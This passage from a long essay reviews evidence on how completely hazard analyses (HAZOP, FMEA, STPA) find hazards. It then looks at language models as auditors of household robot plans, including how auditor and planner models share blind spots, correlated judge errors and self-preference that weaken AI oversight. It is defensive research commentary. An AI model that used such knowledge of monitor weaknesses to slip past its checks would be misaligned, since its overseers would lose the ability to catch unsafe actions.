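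The most serious problem discovered late was a single fault in the control computer's output that could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle and release boiling methanol. The team had noticed this problem earlier in a general form, but its note was ambiguous, and a partial remedy made it look solved.

The percentages are biased because the 100% counts only the hazards the team had found by the end of commissioning. Taylor and colleagues state this assumption, and they wrote the report before the plant had any years of operation. The order of the methods also matters. The action error analysis came second and took 45 person-hours, compared with 25 for the HAZOP, and it is unclear how many of the HAZOP's 70 hazards it would have found if it had come first.

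Applying guide words to steps turned up most of the hazards in the study, which is encouraging for checking robot plans. But 20 hazards appeared only at the plant. An analyst who reads a robot's plan without seeing the bedroom could miss similar hazards, and has much less detail to work from than the team had in its drawings.

### Percentages of different things

Other studies have produced much higher figures for HAZOP. Suokas, a safety researcher, ran experiments that compared several methods, and Caseley, Guerra and Froome, in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, summarise his results. He used three measures:

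- *Coverage* is the share of the hazards known from the experiment that a method found, counting only the kinds of hazard it is designed to look for. HAZOP scored 89%.
- *Validity* is the share of the hazards in accident reports that the method had identified. HAZOP scored 71%.
- *Reliability* is the share of all the hazards known from the experiment that one person or team found. With HAZOP it reached 100% in only one of three experiments, and fell as low as 50% when the count included the deviations and standing conditions behind the hazards.

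The 89% coverage is consistent with the 35% from Denmark because the Danish figure is a share of all hazards visible on the drawings, including the operator errors that the HAZOP was not set up to find. If that HAZOP also covered 89% of the hazards it was set up to find, those made up only about 39% of the plant's hazards (0.35 / 0.89).

Accident reports can show which hazards an analysis missed, and researchers have tested FMEA this way. For *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) recruited two teams from two teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. Each team did its own FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then compared the failures the teams listed with 22 incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years.

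The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22 incidents, or 59%. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although they were the most common problem in the trust's records. Adding a row for them to the table would have raised the score to 91%. Applying the guide word "no" to the step "give the dose" produces that row. As in the workshop on the MIRAS walking frame, people working without guide words overlooked the possibility that an action would not happen.

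Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 other staff to review the results. Only three replied, all consultants, and one pointed out that the teams had missed checks for allergies and records of the patient's weight and age. Three replies are too few to estimate reliably how many gaps a proper review would have found.

The number of hazards missed also depends on who drew up the list. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a facilitator at a British radiotherapy centre listed 34 ways that lung treatment could fail. The team then met and removed two and added four, so the facilitator alone had found 32 of the final 36. Before the meeting, team members' scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on half of the 34 failures.

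### Where the figure of one half comes from

Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018), in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards we need*, write that studies commonly find that analysts had identified "only half of the important scenarios". They mention studies that check after an incident whether anyone had predicted it, but their abstract names none of these studies.

A paper from the year before, by an overlapping group, contains two possible origins. Park, Bansod and colleagues (2017), in *A New Semi-Automated HAZID Method for More Comprehensive Identification of Hazardous Scenarios*, retell a count by Kaszniak, who went through 46 investigation reports by the US Chemical Safety Board. In 21 of the cases, the accident had something to do with hazard analysis:

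- In nine, nobody had done a hazard analysis.
- In eight, the analysis had not taken account of lessons from the past.
- In four, the analysis had not identified a credible scenario for the accident.

The last two groups make up 12 of the 21 cases, or 57%. These 12 are the only accidents that had an earlier analysis, and all of them count as oversights. Park and colleagues present the 57% as the share of previously analyzed accidents in which the team had overlooked something, but that share is 12 of 12. The 57% is a share of all 21 of Kaszniak's cases, and it does not measure how many scenarios a typical HAZOP finds.

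A rival method, Process Flow Failure Model analysis, more than doubled the number of scenarios identified in its case studies, according to the same paper. That would mean the original analyses had found fewer than half. The count includes all scenarios, though, so it doesn't show how many of the extra ones were important.

Neither source supports the statement that teams foresee half of the important scenarios. The figures from Suokas (71%) and from Shebl and colleagues (59%) measure something closer to what the statement describes, and both are higher than half. Other reviews raise the same concern without giving a number. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment, and Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, call scenario identification its Achilles heel. But Pasman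 and Rogers co-wrote all four of these papers, so the agreement between the papers adds little evidence.

Even a well-documented figure of one half would need careful interpretation, because accidents are a biased sample of hazards. Suppose a plant has 100 equally likely accident scenarios. The HAZOP finds 90 of them, and the resulting safeguards make each of those ten times less likely. For every 10 accidents from the 10 missed scenarios, there will then be 9 from the 90 that the team found. An investigator would conclude that the team had foreseen only 9 accidents in 19, or 47%, although it had found 90% of the scenarios. With more effective safeguards, the share of accidents foreseen would be even lower.

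### Estimating what two teams both missed

A method called *capture–recapture* can estimate the number of missed hazards from two lists of hazards, without waiting for accidents. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, tag them and put them back. If half the tagged fish turn up in a second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish.

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another, working separately, finds 35, of which 20 are also on the first list. The second team has found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards, there must be 35 / 0.5 = 70. In general,

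estimated total = (first list × second list) / hazards on both lists,

which here is 40 × 35 / 20 = 70. Together the teams found 40 + 35 − 20 = 55, so both missed about 15.

Caseley and colleagues tried this on a British defence project in which two companies were competing to supply equipment for a military land vehicle. Both had to analyse its hazards from the same user requirements and under the same safety standard. An independent auditor compared their hazard lists halfway through the assessment phase, and a second auditor, who had not seen the first comparison, compared them again at the end. The table leaves out some optional features that the customer later dropped.

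| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on the first company's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on the second company's list | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards in all | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 11.5 | 0.9 |

By the end, each company had found 85–88% of the estimated total, and together they seemed to have missed only one hazard. At some point in the comparison, one company had not identified "exposure to excessive vibration" and the other had not identified "inadequate ventilation", though both hazards look obvious.

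The counts in the table are also unstable. As the designs matured, the estimated total fell from 67.5 to 46.9, and the number of hazards the companies had found fell too. Part of the difficulty is deciding when two entries describe the same hazard. One company listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, while the other wrote "human error". If the second auditor had accepted five fewer matches, the estimated total would have been 40 × 41 / 30 = 54.7, and the estimated number of hazards both companies missed would have risen from about one to about four.

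Even when the companies identified the same hazard, they sometimes disagreed on its severity. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 shared hazards. For two hazards, the ratings were three levels apart, with one company calling the hazard negligible and the other calling it catastrophic. Some of the differences had good reasons, such as one design using more toxic materials.

### When both teams have the same blind spot

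Some hazards are easier to find than others. Everyone will notice an exposed blade, but a slow chemical reaction may occur to nobody. The formula assumes, however, that the second team is just as likely to find a hazard the first team missed as one it found.

The system in the earlier example, with counts of 40, 35 and 20 hazards, might have 30 more that neither team could have thought of, perhaps because neither included a chemist. The three counts would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 70. The true total would be 100, and the teams would have missed 45 hazards instead of 15.

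The error appears even when teams have some chance of finding every hazard. Suppose each of two teams has an 80% chance of finding each of 50 easy hazards and a 20% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. Each team will find about 50 hazards, 40 easy and 10 hard. They will share about 50 × 0.8² + 50 × 0.2² = 34, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 34 ≈ 74. Together they will have found about 66, so the estimate implies that both missed about eight, when they actually missed about 34.

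More generally, if the teams find shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the *N* real hazards, and a share *p*₁₂ is on both lists, the formula gives

*N* × *p*₁*p*₂ / *p*₁₂.

This equals *N* only if the two teams find hazards independently, so that *p*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂. When both teams tend to find the same hazards, *p*₁₂ is larger than *p*₁*p*₂ and the estimate is too low.

For example, neither hospital team listed omitted doses, so comparing their lists could not have shown that this hazard was missing. The same would probably have happened in Denmark if a second HAZOP team had studied the distillation unit without operating procedures. Both teams might have found much the same 70 hazards, and the formula would then have estimated a total close to 70 instead of 200.

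This casts doubt on the reassuring result from the defence project. Caseley and colleagues argue that the common requirements, the single standard and the similar experience of the two teams add confidence to their comparison. These similarities do help in comparing the companies, but they weaken the estimate, because similar people following the same standard are likely to overlook the same things. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs independent teams and that hazards that are easy to find can distort its results.

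Choosing very different teams instead makes the estimate too high. If one team looks for broken parts and the other for human errors, their lists may hardly overlap. With 40 and 35 hazards and only five in common, the estimate is 280, most of which may not exist. A robot manufacturer could still learn from comparing two analyses of the same plans, because a small overlap is a clear sign that at least one list is far from complete. A large overlap shows only that the teams think alike.

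### Start-up, shutdown and other unusual work

The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads and audits HAZOP studies, says that 70–80% of major accidents happen outside normal operation. It also says that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited do not properly cover start-up, shutdown and maintenance. The consultancy gives no count behind the 70–80% figure, and it sells HAZOP studies that cover these phases.

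*Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008) is a better source and gives a lower number. Duguid built a database of 1,000 major incidents, and in 45% of them the plant was not in normal operation. The share varied between 37% and 50% across periods, with no clear trend after 1970. Duguid writes "over half" in his advice on training operators, but his table doesn't support that.

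Still, 45% is a lot for work that takes up a small part of a plant's life. If plants spent a tenth of their time on such unusual work, an hour of it would be about seven times as dangerous as an hour of normal running. Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore oil and gas companies and found that some studied unusual operating states separately, while others included them in the HAZOP of normal operation. They considered some of the companies' procedures for studying these states deficient.

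A household robot has hardly any normal operation in this sense. A refinery can hold the same flows and temperatures for months, but each of the robot's tasks begins and ends, and many are interrupted, for example when somebody moves a chair, the battery runs low or a child picks up the object the robot was about to grasp. The robot's equivalent of the HAZOP of normal operation is an analysis of the plan as written, without interruptions, and that may be the situation the robot meets least often.

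Taylor and colleagues recommend also asking, for every step of a procedure, what happens if the step stops partway, if someone restarts it afterwards, and if the plant shuts down during it. In the soup plan, the parent might stop the robot in the hall and restart it ten minutes later. The daughter may have fallen asleep since the robot last checked, and her brother may have moved to the bedside table. The soup contract in the previous section has a condition for stopping the robot but none for restarting it.

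### Do bad studies explain the misses?

HAZOP practitioners tend to blame missed hazards on how a study was run rather than on the method. In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013) lists what a good study needs, including a competent leader, a suitable team, accurate drawings, a design that others have already reviewed and enough time. In his experience, the most common failings are too little time and no prior design review. The Process Improvement Institute goes further and claims that when a study meets conditions like these, its report describes the accidents that happen later.

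There is good evidence that these analyses are often done badly or not done. Duguid judged the HAZOP to be missing or unsatisfactory in 38% of his 1,000 incidents. Since the 1970s, that share has fallen from 40% to 15% in the petroleum industry, but only from 45% to 43% in the chemical industry, so practice could have been much better. In Kaszniak's count, no analysis had been done before nine of the 21 accidents. Hospitals also struggle to complete these analyses. In the trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 topics for an FMEA over six months and completed eight. They lacked the time to complete seven of the others.

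Preparation also improves the studies that do take place. Before studying the distillation unit, the Danish team had analysed a similar plant that the company never built. For the second study, the team printed the most common causes of trouble on its worksheets. It recorded 19 possible disturbances on equipment that appeared in both plants, up from nine in the first study. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the team had just analysed the same kind of equipment.

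The leader's experience also seems to affect how much a HAZOP misses. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) examines 16 HAZOPs of similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia, comparing the safeguards on each worksheet, such as alarms and pressure relief valves, with those on the plant's drawings. Completeness varied considerably with the leader's experience, and it improved when teams later repeated the analysis. The drawings provide a list of correct answers, which hazard studies normally lack. But a team could list every safeguard on the drawings and still miss a hazard that has no safeguard.

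Other evidence is harder for the defenders to explain. In one of Suokas's experiments, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. The two defence companies had qualified safety engineers and each spent about 350 hours on closely related work, yet their lists differed. The Process Improvement Institute itself had pairs of equally expert teams study the same unit at several sites, and each team missed 5% of the major scenarios that the other found. If the teams' misses were independent, both would have missed only about one scenario in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). The real proportion is probably higher, because experts in the same industry share much of their training.

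*On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (Baybutt, 2003) gives four reasons why good teams miss hazards. They tend to dismiss events that no member has experienced. After finding one serious scenario, they may feel they have dealt with that part of the plant and move on. An accident with causes in several nodes is hard to see when the team looks at one node at a time, and nobody can list a type of failure that science has not yet discovered. Baybutt draws these reasons from experience and gives no counts, and he wants to protect analysts from unfair blame in court. But the reasons fit the Danish case well, where a partial remedy led a capable team to lose sight of the boiling methanol.

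The defenders' argument also risks being circular. When a team misses a dangerous reaction because nobody on the site knew about it, the Process Improvement Institute attributes the miss to poor management of safety information. If every miss counts as proof of a bad study, no evidence could show that good studies miss hazards too. A fair test would have someone rate the quality of each study before any accident, then compare how many hazards the good and bad studies missed.

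Better preparation would probably have prevented many of the missed hazards in these studies, especially where there was no analysis or no written procedure. It is less likely to reveal hazards that a whole profession overlooks, and there is no time for it when a robot must act on a request right away, such as a parent asking for soup.

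## Language models as the hazard analyst

A robot that has to act within seconds can't wait for engineers to audit its plans, so a program has to do it. SafeGate already gives part of this job to a language model, which proposes the hazards of each command. Liang and Sin's *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* describes a system that writes about 200 HAZOP worksheet rows in 20 minutes. At that rate, the soup plan's 114 deviations would take about 11 minutes, and several copies of the model could share the rows and finish sooner. Checking that the rows are right is harder than writing them, and Liang and Sin had too little industrial data to do it directly.

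### HAZOP without engineers

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) compared the output of four models with a reference worksheet prepared by experts. They gave GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram and the same prompt.

All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19–37% of their scenarios were semantically valid, meaning that the content was correct and not just the wording. A wrong row can closely resemble a right one, as "the pump stops, so the flow rises" resembles "the pump stops, so the flow falls".

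Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate in the study, only about 13 of those would be valid. An engineer can cross out the other 21, but a robot has nobody to do that. If the robot passed every scenario to a gate like SafeGate's, which defers whenever a hazard has no template, the invalid ones could stop it from doing anything. Like ARGOS's scores, the validity rate doesn't measure completeness.

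The models proposed mostly procedural safeguards, such as telling an operator to check something, when a plant might instead need a relief valve. This would be a problem in a household audit, because a robot can't use "supervise the child" as a guard on an action, even though it is good advice for a parent. The audits would at least be inexpensive. Llama's worksheets cost 1.1 US cents each, so auditing 40 new plans a day at that price would cost 44 cents.

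Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, used more elaborate prompts to analyse a portable water-production plant. They split the analysis into several prompts, gave the model worked examples and had it reason in small steps. People who knew the system then reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers present the model as an aid to engineers in the early stages of a HAZOP and still advise caution.

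Earlier studies reached similar conclusions with older models. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for an STPA of a car's automatic emergency brake and of a system that manages electricity demand. They found it too unreliable to use alone, though they thought it might outperform experts with a carefully designed process. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites two other results. In 2023, Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's hazard-analysis responses, and a 2024 study found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. "Useful" is a weaker standard than "valid", so the fall from 64% to 19–37% doesn't mean that models got worse.

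Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) found in *Large language models powered system safety assessment* that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to build on their own earlier answers when they did an STPA alone. Each step of STPA depends on the one before, so a model could correctly write that hot liquid must stay out of a toddler's reach and then fail to apply this when it examines the command to put down the bowl.

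### Rating the risk

After an analyst describes a hazard, someone has to decide how serious it is. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on this task, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used 3,000 cases from real car-industry projects, with 1,000 held back for the test. Every case concerns the same malfunction, a car that drives its wheels when it should not, but the road, weather, speeds and nearby traffic vary.

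Each model first described the accident and the people at risk. It then rated severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well people could avoid the harm). A lookup table in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, converts these ratings into a safety level from A to D, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

The models nearly always identified who could get hurt, usually scoring above 0.9 out of 1, but the best score for the chain of events leading to the accident was 0.20. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are good at writing plausible hazard descriptions, which seems generous. Some of the low scores may be unfair, though. In one published example, the experts' answer puts the car on a downhill road, but the scenario printed with it doesn't mention a slope.

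The ratings were poor too. GPT-5.5 did best on the safety level, with a macro-F1 of 0.261. It chose the right level in 41.5% of cases. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare levels as much as common ones. A short list of hand-written rules, such as giving the top severity rating whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, had a macro-F1 of 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. For controllability alone, the rules beat 13 of the 18.

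The nine models made one dangerous error much more often when asked to write out their reasoning. They rated 41.0% of the cases that needed level A, B or C as QM, up from 14.9% without written reasoning. ARGOS's human reviewers had also disliked step-by-step output, although its model judge had not. An audit that asks a model to write out its reasoning before rating a hazard may therefore be less safe than one that asks for the rating directly.

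Models also erred by being too cautious. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts judged this easy to control and chose level B. The model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but considered the accident almost unavoidable, which led to level D. A household robot's auditor would have to make similar judgments about whether an adult or a two-year-old could get out of the way in time.

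Like people, the models did better on severity, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.514. This is some support for ranking hazards by severity first.

Results for FMEA look better in some respects. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) had general-purpose models read diagrams of car systems. The models extracted signals and classified components with 92% accuracy, and their severity, occurrence and detection scores were 70–90% accurate, but they could not reliably invent new ways to detect a failure. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, describes language models' scores as inconsistent and in need of expert checks. A manufacturer could have experts do these checks once for each robot skill, so using a model for FMEA of the skills is more promising than having it audit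 each plan unsupervised.

### Four machines and a known answer

Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, reports that GPT-4 Turbo, in the free version of ChatGPT, completely matched the established safety ratings for four machines: a motorised gate, an autonomous transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a rotary printing press. The model had to find hazards and assign a required performance level, from *a* to *e*, to the safety function that guards against each one.

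The model's final answers agree with the published levels because experts kept prompting it until they matched. Its first answers are more informative. They gave the right level for all of the weaving machine's hazards, 75% of the vehicle's and half of the gate's (a third by another of Iyenghar's counts). The prompts also named the main danger. For the gate, the model was told to "focus on the risks of crushing and shearing injuries", so finding those two hazards is weak evidence that it can identify hazards on its own.

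Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Iyenghar uses the name for models that give right answers without solving the problem. But experts who already know the answer and keep prompting until the model gives it create much the same situation.

The transport vehicle is the machine most like a household robot. The model first correctly rated the risk of hitting a worker as level *d*. After the experts asked it to take obstacle detection and other safeguards into account, it wrongly lowered the level to *c*, and they had to correct it. An automatic audit, with no experts to correct it, would have kept the mistake. The model took about 35 minutes, compared with 90 for a manual analysis.

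None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon, the models that controlled the robot arm in Chang and colleagues' tests in November 2026. The newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.5. Newer models would probably do better. But in Chang and colleagues' tests, agents that could recognise a hazard did not reliably avoid it, so better worksheet scores would not be enough to show that a model can audit a plan.

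### What an engineer overlooks after reading the model's list

Several of these researchers want an engineer to check the model's work. Siddique argues that this can produce a worse analysis than the engineer would have produced alone, because someone who has read the model's list searches less widely for hazards. This effect is called the *competence shadow*.

Siddique's example is a humanoid robot that cares for elderly people at home. A model might correctly list mechanical failures and collisions but miss how someone with dementia could misunderstand the robot. An engineer who starts from that list will find it easier to think of another collision than of a different kind of problem.

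Four things reduce the engineer's chance of finding what the model missed. Siddique gives each an illustrative value:

- The list frames the problem, so only 80% of the possible hazards remain easy to think of.
- Checking the model's entries takes 70% of the effort, which leaves 30% for looking further.
- The engineer doubts findings that the model did not make, and keeps only 70% of them.
- Managers see how fast the model works and cut the time for the analysis to 60%.

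Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10, so the engineer has about a tenth of their usual chance of finding a hazard that the model missed.

Siddique measures quality by completeness, the share of safety-critical issues found. The example assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of them and the model alone finds 65%. The table compares four ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Calculated completeness |
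|---|---|---|
| Model first | The model writes a list and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three engineers and the model work separately, then a lead analyst merges their lists | 88% |
| Clerical help | Engineers do the analysis, and the model handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Engineer first | An engineer finishes an analysis, then asks the model what is missing | 90% |

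For the model-first arrangement with one reviewer, the formula is

completeness = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *s* × *h*,

where *m* is the model's completeness, *h* is the engineer's and *s* is the fraction of ability that survives the shadow. This gives 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68, which is 17 points below the engineer working alone.

For *k* engineers and a model working independently, it is

completeness = 1 − *rb* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *m*).

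Here *r* is how strongly the analysts' misses are linked, and *b* is the chance that they all share a blind spot when their misses are linked. With *r* = 0.3, *b* = 0.4 and three engineers, the result is 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 ≈ 0.88. Nearly all of the missing 12% comes from shared blind spots, so a fourth or fifth engineer would hardly help.

Comparing 68% with 88% exaggerates the benefit of independence, because the first figure is for one reviewer and the second is for three analysts. The model-first arrangement reaches 73% with three reviewers, and independent analysis reaches 84% with one engineer. The example is inconsistent, because adding a second list to the engineer's can't reduce the share of hazards found from 85% to 84%. The 85% apparently ignores the shared blind spots that the second formula includes.

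The paper's threshold for safe use also contains an arithmetical error. Siddique writes that an engineer reviewing a model's list does as well as an engineer working alone once the model finds 74% of the hazards, but the paper's own formula gives about 84%, so the model would have to be almost as good as the engineer.

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured the four values in safety engineering. Some look pessimistic: an engineer who puts 30% of the usual effort into searching may well find more than 30% of the usual hazards, because the first hour of a search tends to be the most productive. The model may already have listed the easy ones, though. The conclusion also holds under fairly large changes to the values. With the same 65% and 85%, reading the model's list first makes the analysis worse unless the engineer keeps at least two-thirds of their normal ability to find the hazards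 the model missed.

The best evidence Siddique cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, not safety engineers. Those with AI assistance did 19 percentage points worse on a task beyond the AI's abilities. A similar experiment with safety engineers would be easy to design. One group would see a model's list of hazards before starting and the other would see it afterwards.

When a robot audits its own plan, no engineer takes part, so the audit covers only the hazards the model finds. A model's influence on engineers matters earlier, when the manufacturer's team writes the templates and conditions. If they start by editing a model's list of household hazards, their library of templates and conditions may have the same gaps as the model that later relies on it. Doing their own analysis first would take longer, but they would have to do it only once for each library.

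### When the planner and the auditor make the same mistake

An auditor is most useful when it catches what the planner missed. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that the two may miss the same things if they share a model, a style of prompt or a source of information about the scene. Using a different model for the auditor does not fix the problem of a shared source. If the scene description leaves out the two-year-old brother, an auditor that relies on it cannot account for him.

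A model that audits its own plan may also miss errors it would correct in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often models fail to correct an error in their own output when they can correct the same error in text from elsewhere, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The auditor should therefore at least see the plan in a fresh conversation, as if someone else had written it. Even that may not be enough, because *Verification Mirage* (2026) found in tests on medical images that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

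*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little self-preference when models had to accept a correction to their own draft and a program could confirm that the correction was right. Few judgments about household hazards can be confirmed this way.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models share many mistakes even across companies, so a manufacturer that uses models from two companies could still get the same mistake from both. On one set of multiple-choice questions, 71 models answered more than 14,000 questions each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would match 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*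 (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models as judges of which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Two independent judges with an 8% error rate would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 5% of cases, and each judge would miss more than half of the other's mistakes.

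The researchers convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. The three strong models count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 judges. A panel of ten weaker judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, counts as about 3.5.

Strong and weak models shared few errors, with a correlation of only 0.07. On a set of safety comparisons, the majority vote of a mixed panel of 11 judges was the most accurate, at 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the three strong models. On general questions, the strong models did slightly better than the mixed panel. So a cheap, different model may be worth adding to an audit, though perhaps not as the only auditor.

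Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a different model often helps less than people expect. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose a planner misses 20% of hazards and its auditor misses 10%. If their errors were independent, 2% of hazards would get past both. This rises to 6.3% if the errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average the researchers measured within a family of models, and to 5.1% if the correlation is 0.26, the average across families. Keeping the auditor in the same family but halving its error rate would lower the 6.3% to 4.1%, so in this example a more accurate auditor helps more than one from a different family.

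The correlations come from simple classifiers applied to the internal activity of 15 open-weight models as they processed factual claims. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With a second type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the boy can reach the bowl" and "the boy cannot reach the bowl". If both models label both claims true, they share an error. The check misses the more worrying case in which both models consistently answer that the bowl is out of reach when the boy can reach it.

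These studies used factual questions and comparisons of text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) comes closer to hazard analysis. It tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on readings from physical sensors. The models were almost perfect when one reading passed its safety limit. When several readings were high but all below their limits, none of the five gave a precautionary warning, so a vote among them would not have caught the error. FMEA also has trouble with combinations.

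No published study seems to have counted how often a planner and an auditor miss the same hazard in a robot's plan. Applying capture–recapture to their two hazard lists would underestimate this number. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) studies one model reviewing another's work, but it defines a blind spot as a defect that one model misses and another catches, which excludes defects that both miss.

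### Relying less on the model's judgment

Another option is to replace the second model with a program that applies fixed rules. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) uses a logic checker that compares a plan with a formal safety knowledge base and sends the planner an explanation of any unsafe step. The planner needed 1.1 rounds of correction on average. Such a checker can't share a language model's blind spots about the rules it contains, but it can't detect hazards outside its knowledge base.

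Fixed rules also work well for testing planners. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) presents 12,279 planning tasks whose dangers software can check for. Among models that completed over 90% of the tasks, between 48% and 81% of the completed plans were safe. The software could grade the plans because researchers had encoded each task's dangers beforehand, which nobody has done for a family's kitchen.

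A more modest approach lets the model do the analysis but controls its form. In a tool from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, engineers lead the work and the model fills in standard outputs between fixed checkpoints. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a tool for STPA. The software creates four empty slots for each command, one for each way it can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies.

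The soup plan's five calls would produce 20 slots, and the model could not skip any of them. This would prevent omissions like that of the hospital FMEA teams, who never listed missed doses. The slots would help less with the brother's accident. It belongs in the slot for giving the command to place the bowl, but the model could fill that slot with a spill on the bedclothes without listing the accident.

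The same researchers then applied STPA to their own tool. They treated the language model, the automatic checks, the comparison between models, the export function and the engineer on duty as controllers, and asked how each could act unsafely. For example, the tool might fail to log a call to the model, email a report that still contains errors, or let a doctored system description influence the analysis. From these cases they derived eight rules for running the tool, adding to the 21 they already had for the analyses it writes. Under one of the new rules, the tool cannot email a report with unresolved errors unless an engineer gives a written reason.

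As a test, the tool analysed its own design. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 analysis rules and all eight operating rules. A weaker pair of models recovered 12 analysis rules and three operating rules. The scoring was crude because a program searched the text for certain wording and could not tell a good argument from a passing mention.

On 20 adversarial test cases, the analysis rules raised the model's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect.

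A weakness of using the tool to analyse itself is that the same models may overlook the same faults in themselves. The eight operating rules also deal mostly with logs, versions, data protection and security. They would help an investigator find out after an accident which model audited the soup plan and what it wrote, but they would not make the model include the boy in its audit.
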